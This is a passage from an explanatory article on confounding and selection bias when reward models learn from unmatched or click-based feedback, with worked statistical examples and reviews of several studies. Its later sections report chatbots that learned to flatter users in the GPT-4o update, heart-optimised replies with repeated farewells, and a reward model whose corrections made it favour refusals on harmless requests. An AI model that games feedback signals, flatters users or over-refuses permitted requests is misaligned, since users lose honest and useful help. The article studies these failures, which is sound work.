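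In the steps example, answers to easy prompts now score 0.68 with steps and −0.13 without. Answers to hard prompts score 0.14 with steps and −0.67 without. Steps still add 0.81 in both groups, while the gap between easy and hard prompts falls from 2.77 to 0.54. A gap remains because each prompt's scores are now relative to its own bad answers. Most bad answers to hard prompts also show their steps, so steps distinguish good answers to those prompts less clearly.

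The weights also make it easier to use one shift for all prompts, despite the normalisation constraint on implicit rewards. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model that produces responses like those in the log, weighting reduces the difference between the shifts for easy and hard prompts from 2.30 to 0.07.

A scorer that sees only the feature and not the prompt still gets the wrong value:

| | With steps | Without steps | Odds ratio for steps |
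|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 468 | 680 | |
| Bad answers, unweighted | 532 | 320 | 0.41 |
| Bad answers, weighted | 341 | 807 | 1.63 |

Weighting bad answers to easy prompts by 4.56 and bad answers to hard prompts by 0.49 gives the bad examples the same 820 to 328 ratio of easy to hard prompts as the good examples. The weighted estimate of 1.63 now has the right sign, but it is below the correct 2.25 for the same reason that Pearce's matched table gave 1.68 instead of 2.00. This weighting is a form of matching, and matched data still need an analysis that adjusts for the prompt. In a reward model, that adjustment has to come from how the network itself processes the prompt.

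Imperfect weights remove less of the confounding. If the weights come from a classifier that is right about difficulty 90% of the time, the same feature-only scorer gets an odds ratio of 0.85, which still makes steps look harmful. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, the odds ratio is 1.11.

### How well the weights worked

The experiment with ShareGPT and FLAN is the closest test of the weights. When only 25% of the prompts had both a good and a bad answer, KTO and unweighted BCO fell below the starting model on FLAN, but weighted BCO did not. We would expect this result if the weights reduced the push against answers to FLAN prompts. Reducing the weight of all bad examples equally might have had some of the same effect, so it would be a useful control.

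Jung and colleagues also measured the shift and the weights separately. These are the trained model's win rates:

| | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Without the weights | 12.18% | 13.75% |
| With the weights | 14.84% | 16.16% |

The weights add 2.7 percentage points to the win rate without the shift and 2.4 with it, somewhat more than the shift adds. But the model had only 1.6 billion parameters, GPT-4 was the judge, and the table has no error bars. If there were 1,000 comparisons, a win rate of 14% would have a margin of error of about 2 points, so chance could explain part of a difference this size. The win rates of 21.59% and 25.09% in the paper's text also don't match the table. The experiment is encouraging, but it can't establish how much the weights help.

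The version of the paper published in 2025 kept the bound and the shift but dropped the weights. Its experiments are stronger in other ways, with four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds for each training run. With GPT-4o as the judge, BCO performed about as well as DPO on two datasets of matched pairs. On HelpSteer2, where answers with the top helpfulness rating counted as good and all others as bad, BCO beat DPO with all four models.

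That last result is weak evidence about confounding by prompt, because more than three-quarters of the prompts had the same good-rate of 50%. The data consisted of 7,221 prompts with two answers each. Jung and colleagues had excluded pairs with equal ratings, so no prompt could have two good answers. Since 38.65% of the answers were good, about 5,580 prompts had one good and one bad answer, and the other 1,640 or so had two bad ones. Jung and colleagues name the lack of real-world tests with binary labels as the main limitation of their work.

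Developers can still use the weights. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, the BCO documentation in its open-source training library, describes them as an option for logs in which the good and bad examples have very different prompts.

### Disease risk scores and propensity scores

Epidemiologists often compress many confounders into one number, such as a disease risk score, which is the chance of the outcome given the confounders, or a propensity score, which is the chance of the exposure given them. In preference data, the outcome is a good label and the exposure is a feature of the answer, such as showing the steps. BCO's classifier predicts the label from the prompt, so it estimates a disease risk score.

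Weighting by the good-rate is much more practical than weighting by propensity scores. A reward model has to learn the value of thousands of features at once, and each feature would need its own propensity score. The good-rate depends only on the prompt, so the same weights work for every feature.

The disadvantage is that a prompt's good-rate already includes some of the effect of the features. In the steps example, the two prompts have good-rates of 82% and 32.8%, but their answers without steps are good 80% and 20% of the time. Epidemiologists can reduce this problem by estimating disease risk only among unexposed people. A reward model's training data has no equivalent group, because every answer has some length, tone and format.

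Investigators can check whether propensity scores have worked without looking at the outcome. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* (Austin, 2009) demonstrates this with 9,104 heart attack survivors. A third of them left hospital with a prescription for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. High blood fats were recorded for 58% of the people with a prescription and 19% of those without. The standardised difference, which divides the gap between two averages by a typical standard deviation, was 0.91. Matching people with similar propensity scores produced 2,430 pairs, in which the largest standardised difference for any of the 24 recorded characteristics was 0.03. Some researchers treat 0.1 as the level at which an imbalance matters, although Austin notes that there is no consensus.

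A developer can use the same check on the prompts of good and bad examples. In the steps example, 71% of good answers and 21% of bad ones belong to easy prompts, a standardised difference of 1.17. Correct weights reduce this difference to zero. With weights from the classifier with 90% accuracy, the shares are 71% and 48%, a standardised difference of 0.48.

The check has to use something other than the classifier's own predictions, because the weighted examples in this case would look perfectly balanced by those predictions. Austin similarly warns that comparing the estimated propensity scores of two groups doesn't show whether the model that produced them is correct. For a preference log, a developer could have people or a separate model rate the difficulty of a few hundred prompts, then compare the weighted average difficulty of the good and bad examples.

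### Why propensity weighting gives a different odds ratio

True propensity weighting weights each example by 1 divided by the probability of the exposure it had. In the steps example, the propensity score for showing steps is 20% on easy prompts and 80% on hard ones. An easy answer with steps gets a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, and an easy answer without them gets 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. On hard prompts, the two weights are swapped.

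After weighting, half of the answers with steps come from easy prompts and half from hard ones, and the same is true of the answers without steps. Of the answers with steps, 63% are good, the average of 90% and 36%. Of the answers without steps, 50% are good, the average of 80% and 20%. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{0.63/0.37}{0.50/0.50}=1.70.$$

The odds ratio of 1.70 is below 2.25, even though difficulty no longer confounds the comparison, because it is a marginal odds ratio. It compares what would happen over the whole set of prompts if every answer showed its steps with what would happen if none did. The 2.25 is a conditional odds ratio, which compares answers whose prompts are equally difficult.

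The two differ because merging groups averages their probabilities, not their log-odds. With steps, the log-odds are 2.20 on easy prompts and −0.58 on hard ones, which average 0.81, but the average probability of 63% has log-odds of 0.53. Without steps, the log-odds are zero either way, because 80% and 20% are equally far from 50%. The effect of steps is therefore 0.81 if one averages log-odds and 0.53 if one averages probabilities first. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible because merging groups can change it even without confounding. A difference in percentages doesn't change this way. Steps raise the good-rate by 10 points on easy prompts and 16 on hard ones, and the overall increase is the average of the two, 13 points.

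The 1.63 from BCO's weights and the 1.70 from propensity weights measure different things, although they are close. The 1.63 comes from matched data without the adjustment that matching requires, whereas the 1.70 is a correct marginal effect. The relevant figure for ranking answers to a given prompt is 2.25. A scorer based on 1.70 would still prefer the answer with steps, but would add 0.53 for the steps instead of 0.81.

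A model that conditions on difficulty gives an odds ratio of 2.25 with either set of weights. Developers who find a lower odds ratio after weighting should therefore check whether their model conditions on the prompt before concluding that confounding remains.

### Propensity scores when the label decides what enters the data

Case-control studies complicate propensity scores because investigators recruit people according to the outcome. Mésidor, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Use of causal inference methods in case–control studies* that if an exposure raises the risk of a disease, exposed people will be more common in the study than in the population. This distorts a propensity score estimated from the study.

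The same happens when developers oversample one label, as Han and colleagues did with hearts. If a developer keeps all the good answers in the steps example but only a tenth of the bad ones, the share of hard-prompt answers that show their steps rises from 80% to 86%, because good answers show their steps more often. Propensity weights calculated from the 86% share would be wrong for the original log.

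One remedy, which the epidemiologist James Robins proposed in 1999, is to estimate the propensity score among the controls only. This works if the disease is so rare that the controls resemble the whole population. It would suit hearts, which users rarely gave, but not the steps example, where only 76% of the bad answers to hard prompts show their steps.

Månsson and colleagues suggested two other approaches in 2007. One estimates the propensity score from all the controls and a subset of the cases. The other includes disease status in the model that predicts exposure, then calculates everyone's score as if they were a control. Mésidor and colleagues point out that both are limited to marginal odds ratios. Simulations also showed that, in samples of moderate size, the exposure's effect can appear to vary with the estimated propensity score when it doesn't. A reward model might similarly learn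 that steps help more on prompts where they are rare, even if the difference isn't real.

Developers usually have an advantage over epidemiologists because they know how they sampled the log. If they kept one bad answer in ten, they can count each bad answer they kept ten times when they estimate the propensity score. Epidemiologists have a similar method, case-control weighting, but it requires knowing how common the disease is in the population.

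Mésidor and colleagues found 23 case-control studies from 2014 to 2024 that used causal methods and met their criteria. More than half used propensity scores, and 35% did not mention correcting for how they had sampled people. The reviewers suspect that propensity scores are popular because they are easy to use and have become associated with causal inference. They stress that a causal conclusion depends on a study's design and assumptions, whatever method it uses.

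### Doubly robust estimation

Propensity weighting fails if the model of the exposure is wrong, and regression fails if the model of the outcome is wrong. A doubly robust method combines the two and, with enough data, gives the right answer if either model is correct.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often answers in the steps example would be good if all of them showed their steps. The correct figure is 63%. Let $g(x)$ be a model's prediction of that rate for prompt $x$, and $e(x)$ the propensity score. With $\ell_i=1$ for a good label and 0 for a bad one, the doubly robust estimate for $N$ prompts is

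$$\frac1N\sum_{i} g(x_i)+\frac1N\sum_{i\,:\,\text{steps}}\frac{\ell_i-g(x_i)}{e(x_i)}.$$

The first sum averages the predictions over all prompts. The second corrects that average using the propensity-weighted prediction errors on answers that showed their steps.

If $g$ ignores difficulty, it predicts the pooled good-rate for answers with steps, 46.8%, for every prompt. With the correct propensity scores of 20% and 80%, the second sum adds 16.2 points, and the estimate is 63%. If $g$ is correct but the developer wrongly sets the propensity score to 50% everywhere, the errors average to zero and the estimate is again 63%. If both models ignore difficulty, the estimate stays at 46.8%.

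*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) applies this idea to texts with one rating each. Its method, doubly robust causal preference optimization, weights each rating by how much more or less likely the new language model is to write the text than the process that produced the data. It also uses an outcome model to predict ratings for further texts. The weights rely on data in which readers were assigned texts at random, so their tastes could not influence which text they saw.

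Lin and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 7B on short texts about the Hong Kong protests. To simulate severe confounding, they trained the outcome model on ratings with the sign reversed, so that a rating of 60 became −60. Training against this outcome model alone made the language model significantly worse in 600 comparisons judged by GPT-4. The doubly robust method's results improved instead, and Lin and colleagues can't yet explain why.

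This shows that a small randomised dataset can protect against a very bad outcome model. But the ratings were for whole texts without prompts, so the experiment didn't test confounding by difficulty or topic. The judgements were also noisy. People agreed with each other at 0.17 and with GPT-4 at 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) developed a doubly robust estimator for matched pairs in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. If the exposure is the whole answer, the propensity score is the probability that the logging model would generate that answer to the prompt. The reference model supplies this probability, and a preference model that predicts which answer wins serves as the outcome model. The estimator's bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is small if both are nearly right and zero if either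 is exactly right.

An experiment with artificial preferences between film reviews tested whether the estimates stay accurate when one of the two models is wrong. The quantity to estimate was the probability that one language model would beat another, known to be 0.681. One condition replaced the preference model with random numbers, and another replaced the reference model with a version that had not been trained on the reviews. With enough data, the estimates were accurate if at least one model was correct. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and hardly fell beyond 800 examples.

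Models trained with the method beat those trained with standard reinforcement learning and DPO at summarising Reddit posts. In dialogue, one version was best on prompts like those in the training data, while another only matched DPO. These results support doubly robust training in general, but they don't test it on unmatched examples, because every comparison was between two answers to the same prompt, which cancels the prompt offset.

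### Overlap and extreme weights

Weighting requires overlap: every kind of prompt must occur among both the good and the bad examples. If every logged answer to a kind of prompt is good, BCO has no bad answers to weight more heavily. If every answer is bad, BCO gives those answers zero weight, which excludes those prompts.

Weighting also becomes unreliable well before overlap fails completely. On prompts with a good-rate of 99%, each bad answer counts 99 times, so one mislabelled answer can have more influence than dozens of ordinary ones. Even with the moderate weights in the steps example, the 852 bad answers carry about as much information as 338 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$.

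A common remedy is to limit the weights. By default, Hugging Face's implementation trains its prompt classifier on 1,024 prompts and keeps the estimated ratio between 0.5 and 10. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, these limits allow full correction for good-rates between 33% and 91%. Outside that range, some of the prompt offset remains. At a good-rate of 99%, the offset is 4.6 without weighting and 2.3 with limited weights. Most of the offset remains on prompts where nearly all the answers are bad. At a good-rate of 5%, for example, it only goes from −2.9 to −2.3.

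In the formula for the weighted odds, only the ratio between the weights of good and bad answers to a prompt matters for removing the offset. A developer can therefore multiply each good answer by $P(\text{bad}\mid x)$ and each bad answer by $P(\text{good}\mid x)$, so that no weight exceeds 1. Epidemiologists use similar overlap weights with propensity scores. In the steps example, assuming the good-rates are known, the effective sample sizes would be about 775 good and 700 bad answers, compared with 1,148 and 338 under BCO's weights. Prompts with almost only good or almost only bad answers would have little influence. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn how to rank answers, because such prompts contain few comparisons.

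Weights based on the probability of the whole answer have a worse problem, because small differences per token compound. If a new model makes each token 2% more probable than the logging model did, a 300-token answer gets a ratio of $1.02^{300}$, or about 380. Xu and colleagues assume that such ratios have an upper limit, and in practice they cut off extreme values. The cutoff makes training more stable, but the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, even if the reference model is correct.

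### Unmeasured confounders

Weighting can balance only the differences that the weighting model captures. The embeddings in BCO may separate poems from programs but not hard programming problems from easy ones. A doubly robust method doesn't solve this if both of its models omit the same confounder, as the estimate of 46.8% showed. Lin and colleagues note that their method doesn't need randomised data if the outcome model includes every confounder, but that the full set is rarely known for text.

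Chatbot logs have an advantage over most medical records because the propensity score can be known. A language model usually draws its answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the prompt and the settings. The score is therefore known if the developer records the prompt, the settings and the model version. Two users for whom these are the same have the same chance of getting an answer with steps, whatever their tastes. The recorded prompt has to include everything the model saw, such as earlier messages and stored facts about the user.

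Drawing answers at random doesn't make users who write different prompts comparable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions and get answers with more jargon. They also like jargon more than other users do. A reward model trained on their ratings could give medical answers with jargon higher scores for everyone. Expertise is then an unmeasured confounder because it affects both the prompt and the rating.

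Weighting by topic would not correct this. It could give the good and bad examples the same share of specialised medical questions, but nearly everyone who rated those questions would still be an expert. The developer would need to record raters' expertise and have ratings from both experts and non-experts on similar questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as overlap within each group of users, meaning that each group must have some chance of seeing every relevant combination of prompt and answer. Assigning prompts to raters at random would provide this overlap, although a rater without medical training may be unable to judge whether a specialised answer is correct.

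## What if users decide when to give feedback?

Matching, regression and weighting all compare answers that have labels. In a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, an answer has a label only if the user chooses to rate it, and most don't. If that choice depends on both how good the answer was and what it looked like, comparing the labelled answers can give misleading results even when they all respond to the same prompt. Epidemiologists call this selection bias. Statisticians say labels are missing not at random when the chance of a missing label depends on what the label would have been.

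A confounder influences both a feature of an answer and the answer's label. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that selection bias instead arises when the feature and the label both influence whether the answer enters the data. Adjusting for more properties of the prompt doesn't remove selection bias.

### When selection changes the odds ratio

To see selection bias without confounding, take only the 1,000 hard prompts from the steps example. Difficulty is now the same everywhere, and showing the steps multiplies the odds of a good answer by 2.25. The table shows what a log would contain if users rated only some of the answers:

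| Answers that users rate | With steps | Without steps | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 288 good, 512 bad | 40 good, 160 bad | 2.25 |
| 25% of good ones, 50% of bad ones | 72 good, 256 bad | 10 good, 80 bad | 2.25 |
| 25% of all answers, but 75% of bad ones with steps | 72 good, 384 bad | 10 good, 40 bad | 0.75 |

If dissatisfied users click twice as often, the good-rate falls from 32.8% to 19.6%, but the odds ratio doesn't change. Sampling by outcome in a sound case-control study doesn't change the odds ratio either. *Collider scope*, a study of selection in genetic research, notes that logistic regression can still give an unbiased odds ratio when the outcome drives selection.

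In the last row, users who read the steps find the mistake and complain, while users who get a wrong answer without steps often don't notice, so showing the steps now appears harmful. Matching on difficulty can't correct this, because all the prompts are already hard.

Bayes' rule gives the general condition. Among rated answers, the log-odds of a good label are

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{good}\mid x,y)+\log\frac{P(\text{rated}\mid x,y,\text{good})}{P(\text{rated}\mid x,y,\text{bad})}.$$

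The added term compares how often users rate a good answer and a bad one, so a low response rate is harmless in itself. What matters is whether the ratio varies:

- If the ratio is the same everywhere, every score shifts by the same constant.
- If it varies only with the prompt, it adds to the prompt offset and leaves the order of the answers to each prompt intact.
- If it varies with the answer, it can change that order. In the last row of the table, it lowers the log-odds by 1.10 for answers with steps and by nothing for the others, which turns the correct 0.81 into −0.29.

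Selection can therefore create confounding by prompt where none existed. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's poems and 80% of its programs are good. Users rate 5% of the poems, 5% of the good programs and 25% of the bad programs. Of every 1,000 poems, 40 get a thumbs-up and 10 a thumbs-down, so the logged good-rate is the correct 80%. Of every 1,000 programs, 40 get a thumbs-up and 50 a thumbs-down, so the logged good-rate is only 44%. A reward model could then penalise any feature typical of programs. Weighting by the logged good-rate would help prevent this, but it wouldn't reveal that the programs are as good as the poems.

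*Bias due to differential participation in case-control studies* reports a similar split in simulations where the participation rate among controls depended on their schooling. The estimated effect of the exposure stayed correct, but the estimated effect of schooling was wrong, and correcting it required data on the whole population.

Selection that depends on feature and label together has a well-known counterpart in medicine. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* describes a study in which MacMahon and colleagues compared the coffee consumption of people with pancreatic cancer with that of other patients of the same doctors. Some of those other patients may have cut down on coffee because of their own illnesses. The cancer patients would then drink more coffee than the comparison group, even if coffee had no effect on cancer.

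Selection isn't always this damaging. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* compared people who had agreed to have their health insurance records linked with everyone in the same survey. The odds ratio between smoking and having had a rectal examination was 0.76 in the consenting group and 0.69 overall. The investigators could make this comparison because they had data on everyone, which a developer with only a log of clicks doesn't have.

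### Estimating quality from the users who click

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested whether statistical methods can recover a chatbot's average quality from such a log. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback with four answers each, and counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10, which made 62% of the answers good. An algorithm grouped about half of the prompts into 18 topics and discarded the rest because they fitted no topic.

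Morandi and Viswanathan then simulated users. In each topic, satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of answers, and dissatisfied users rated up to ten times as many. The clicks themselves were always accurate. The study compared seven ways to estimate the share of good answers:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of thumbs-up among the ratings | 26% | |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 38% | |
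| Bayesian, response depends on topic only | 36% | 33–40% |
| Bayesian, one quality and two response rates overall | 37% | 19–59% |
| Bayesian, quality varies by topic, response rates don't | 85% | 83–86% |
| Bayesian, both vary by topic, weak assumptions | 30% | 14–53% |
| Bayesian, both vary by topic, informed assumptions | 55% | 38–72% |

Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to topics with few ratings. It doesn't help much here, because within each topic it still treats satisfied and dissatisfied users as equally likely to click.

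More flexible models don't solve the problem by themselves. For each topic, the log provides two numbers, the thumbs-up and the thumbs-down. There are three unknowns: the quality, the response rate of satisfied users and that of dissatisfied users. If dissatisfied users respond $\kappa$ times as often as satisfied ones and a share $u$ of the ratings is positive, then the true share of good answers $q$ satisfies

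$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\kappa\,\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

If 26% of all ratings are positive, $q$ is 26% for $\kappa=1$, 47% for $\kappa=2.5$, 62% for $\kappa=4.7$ and 78% for $\kappa=10$. All four pairs of values fit the log equally well.

The informed model therefore adds outside knowledge by assuming that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that $\kappa$ is around 2.5, with a wide range allowed around both values. In 50 simulation runs, its interval always contained the true quality, while the interval of the model that lets response depend only on topic never did. The informed model also stayed within 13 percentage points of the true quality when Morandi and Viswanathan varied the upper limit on $\kappa$ from 1 to 30. But when dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the informed model was off by 12.5 points, while simple weighting was off by 0.2.

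These results are partly due to how well the assumptions matched the simulation, in which satisfied users responded 7% of the time on average. A real developer would have to get the numbers elsewhere. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting $\kappa$ to the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, which is right if about half of the answers are good. They argue that the error is tolerable as long as between 30% and 70% of answers are good. But in the deployed system they cite as motivation, 34% of ratings were positive and an estimated 83% of answers were good. Their method would give a $\kappa$ of 1.9 for that system, while the value calculated from both figures is 9.5.

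They also recommend checking the result against a small set of answers labelled by people. Such a set could often replace the model. If people label 400 answers drawn at random, the margin of error for the average quality is about 5 points, with no assumption about who clicks, whereas the informed model's interval was typically 40 points wide.

The simulated response rates depended on the topic and the label but not on other properties of the answer. This kind of selection changes only a reward model's offset for each topic, so it wouldn't reverse the value of a feature within a topic.

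### When no click means nothing

With hearts, copies and shares, users can express only approval. The chance of a heart is the chance that the user likes the reply, multiplied by the chance that a user who likes it gives one. A reply can therefore score higher because users are more likely to like it or because those who like it are more likely to react.

Meta's experience with hearts suggests that the second factor matters. Han and colleagues observed that people often used a heart to end a conversation warmly. They trained chatbots against their heart predictor and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the predictor and by 28% with a weight three times as large. Heavy optimisation also produced repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and scores for helpfulness and safety fell. A farewell may lead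 a contented user to react without making the reply more useful, though the experiment can't rule out that some users liked the farewells.

The heart predictor was very good at predicting hearts. For ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Using the same prompts for every version removes differences in prompt offset. But both measures were based on hearts, so their agreement doesn't show that replies with more hearts were better.

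Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to separate liking an answer from reacting to it. Their example is that users often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. Their method, ImplicitRM, assigns answers to four groups according to whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was disposed to act. The log records a copy only when both are true, so the other three groups look identical in it.

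One network estimates the chance that the user liked the answer, and another estimates the chance that the user was disposed to act. If these are 80% and 30% for an answer that nobody copied, the method calculates:

- liked it but wasn't disposed to act: $0.8\times0.7=0.56$
- disliked it and was disposed to act: $0.2\times0.3=0.06$
- disliked it and wasn't disposed to act: $0.2\times0.7=0.14$

Dividing by their sum, 0.76, gives a 74% chance that the user liked the answer. The cross-entropy loss then counts the answer as 74% good and 26% bad, instead of entirely bad. Training updates both networks and repeats the calculation.

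The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with simulated clicks. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every missing click as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
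| ImplicitRM without learning who acts | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

They also used the reward models to train language models to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of attempts to get harmful answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model responded safely 92.6% of the time after training with ImplicitRM. The figure was 83.8% when missing clicks counted as bad, and 90.6% with the best alternative.

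These are clear gains, but they don't show that ImplicitRM corrects for selection by topic or by features of the answer. In the simulation, every liked answer had the same chance of getting a click, whatever its topic. Counting missing clicks as bad would then make the ideal scores too low without changing their order, and $R^2$ penalises scores that are too low even if the order is right. The better results in safety training suggest that the ranking improved too, but this can't have come from correcting for differences in clicking among liked answers, because the data contained none.

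The theory also has a gap. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct, but clicks alone can't guarantee that. A click rate of 24% could come from users who like 80% of answers and act on 30% of those, or from users who like 40% and act on 60%. The formulas treat the two networks identically, so swapping them wouldn't change how well they fit the log. As in the study by Morandi and Viswanathan, the developer needs information from outside the log to tell which is right, for example by asking a sample of users directly.

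A similar problem arises when a developer labels examples by who wrote them. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* trains a model with one user's writing as good examples and other people's writing as bad ones. A naive version of this penalises whatever the user has in common with the others, including basic competence at the task. To correct for this, the paper's method estimates how much of the other people's writing would also suit the user and subtracts the corresponding part of the loss.

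### Reading satisfaction from replies

WildReward looks for approval or complaint in the user's next message instead of relying on buttons. This gives labels for users who would never click, but it also selects which replies get labels. The last reply in a conversation has no next message, so it never gets a label, whether the user left with what they needed or gave up.

Most of the remaining messages don't help either. Peng and colleagues checked 200 messages by hand and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous reply. They left neutral messages out of the training data instead of counting them as bad, which avoids the false negatives that hearts produce. But follow-up questions count as approval, and whether a satisfied user asks one probably depends on the topic. Users are more likely to ask one after a lesson on photosynthesis than after a birthday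 poem.

To find more approvals, they also relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a message with positive feedback within two turns. This added 12,310 examples and increased the number of positive ones by 29%. In a check of 20 cases, 90% supported the relabelling. But the method transfers approval from one reply to another because they share a topic, so some of these labels may describe the conversation more than the reply.

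Despite this, the resulting reward model ranks answers well. On the hardest level of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the less appealing style, the larger WildReward model chose correctly in 69.7% of comparisons, while the best of eight conventional reward models reached 62.8%. On RewardBench, the larger WildReward model scored 86.0%, below the best conventional model's 95.1%. Both tests compare answers to the same prompt, so prompt offsets can't have helped. Selected, unmatched feedback can evidently teach a model a good deal about the answers themselves.

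Peng and colleagues also trained reward models on equally large datasets from different numbers of users. Data from ten times as many users gave better results at every dataset size they tried. One possible reason is that the habits of a few talkative users then have less influence.

Correcting one-sided feedback can overshoot. The 572 corrected labels for proper refusals had a large effect on sensitive requests, but they also lowered the smaller model's accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right choice, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The corrections seem to have taught the model to favor refusals in general. Han and colleagues had the opposite problem with hearts. They tried to filter out feedback that punished proper refusals, but saw little improvement and relied on their separate safety model instead.

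### Users with different aims

Even if every user rated every answer, the ratings would depend on what each user wanted. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this with HH-RLHF, a dataset of matched pairs in two parts. In one part, people asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies, and the labels mark the more harmless answer as better. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat helpfulness and harmlessness as two aims that raters can have. The aim is a confounder because it is tied to both the prompts and the labels.

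An extended version of the dataset has artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as which answer to a provocation is more helpful. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's aim, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. Each training set had 30,000 pairs. They compared three reward models, all of which knew the rater's aim:

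- The base model receives the aim as an extra input.
- The multi-head model computes one shared representation of the prompt and answer, then uses a separate output network for each aim.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the aim from the shared representation. Training changes the representation to make the guess fail, which should remove information about the type of prompt.

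The table shows their accuracy on new pairs in which the prompt type did not match the aim:

| Prompts matching the aim in training | Base | Multi-head | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

On pairs where the two did match, accuracy rose as the correlation increased, from 60.9% to 64.1% for the base model and from 66.3% to 68.4% for the adversarial one. A developer who tested only on data like the training set would see an improvement even though the model had become worse on other data.

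The adversarial model helps only if the data contain some mismatched pairs. Without any, it did slightly worse than the base model. Raising the share to 10%, or about 3,000 pairs, increased its accuracy on mismatched pairs by 5.4 points and the base model's by 1.0 point. A small amount of deliberately collected data may therefore help more than changing the model, and doing both works best.

The training data was all matched pairs, but matching can't show how a different kind of user would have judged the same two answers. The experiment also gave the models each rater's aim, which click logs don't record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users for their reasons, or inferring their aims from their history and other context.

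### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known product failure involving this kind of feedback is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the new signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. User feedback can favor agreeable replies, and in some cases the chatbot's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

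Tests before the release didn't prevent it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery then, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings were also part of the training signal, so a bias in who clicks, or in what they click for, could have affected both the training and the trial results.

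Meta's trials of its social chatbots relied less on clicks. Nie and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions and measured how many used the chatbot over a week, whether or not they rated anything. Their second measure, average use, included only people who used the chatbot at all. This reintroduces some selection, because a version that attracts extra occasional users can lower the average without anyone using the chatbot less.

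The GPT-4o case shows that a company used unmatched feedback to train a product with 500 million weekly users, but it isn't evidence that confounding by prompt caused the flattery. OpenAI's accounts don't identify which prompts the ratings came from or how the share of good ratings differed between them. A preference for agreement is a response to the answer itself, and people can also have it when they compare two answers to the same prompt.
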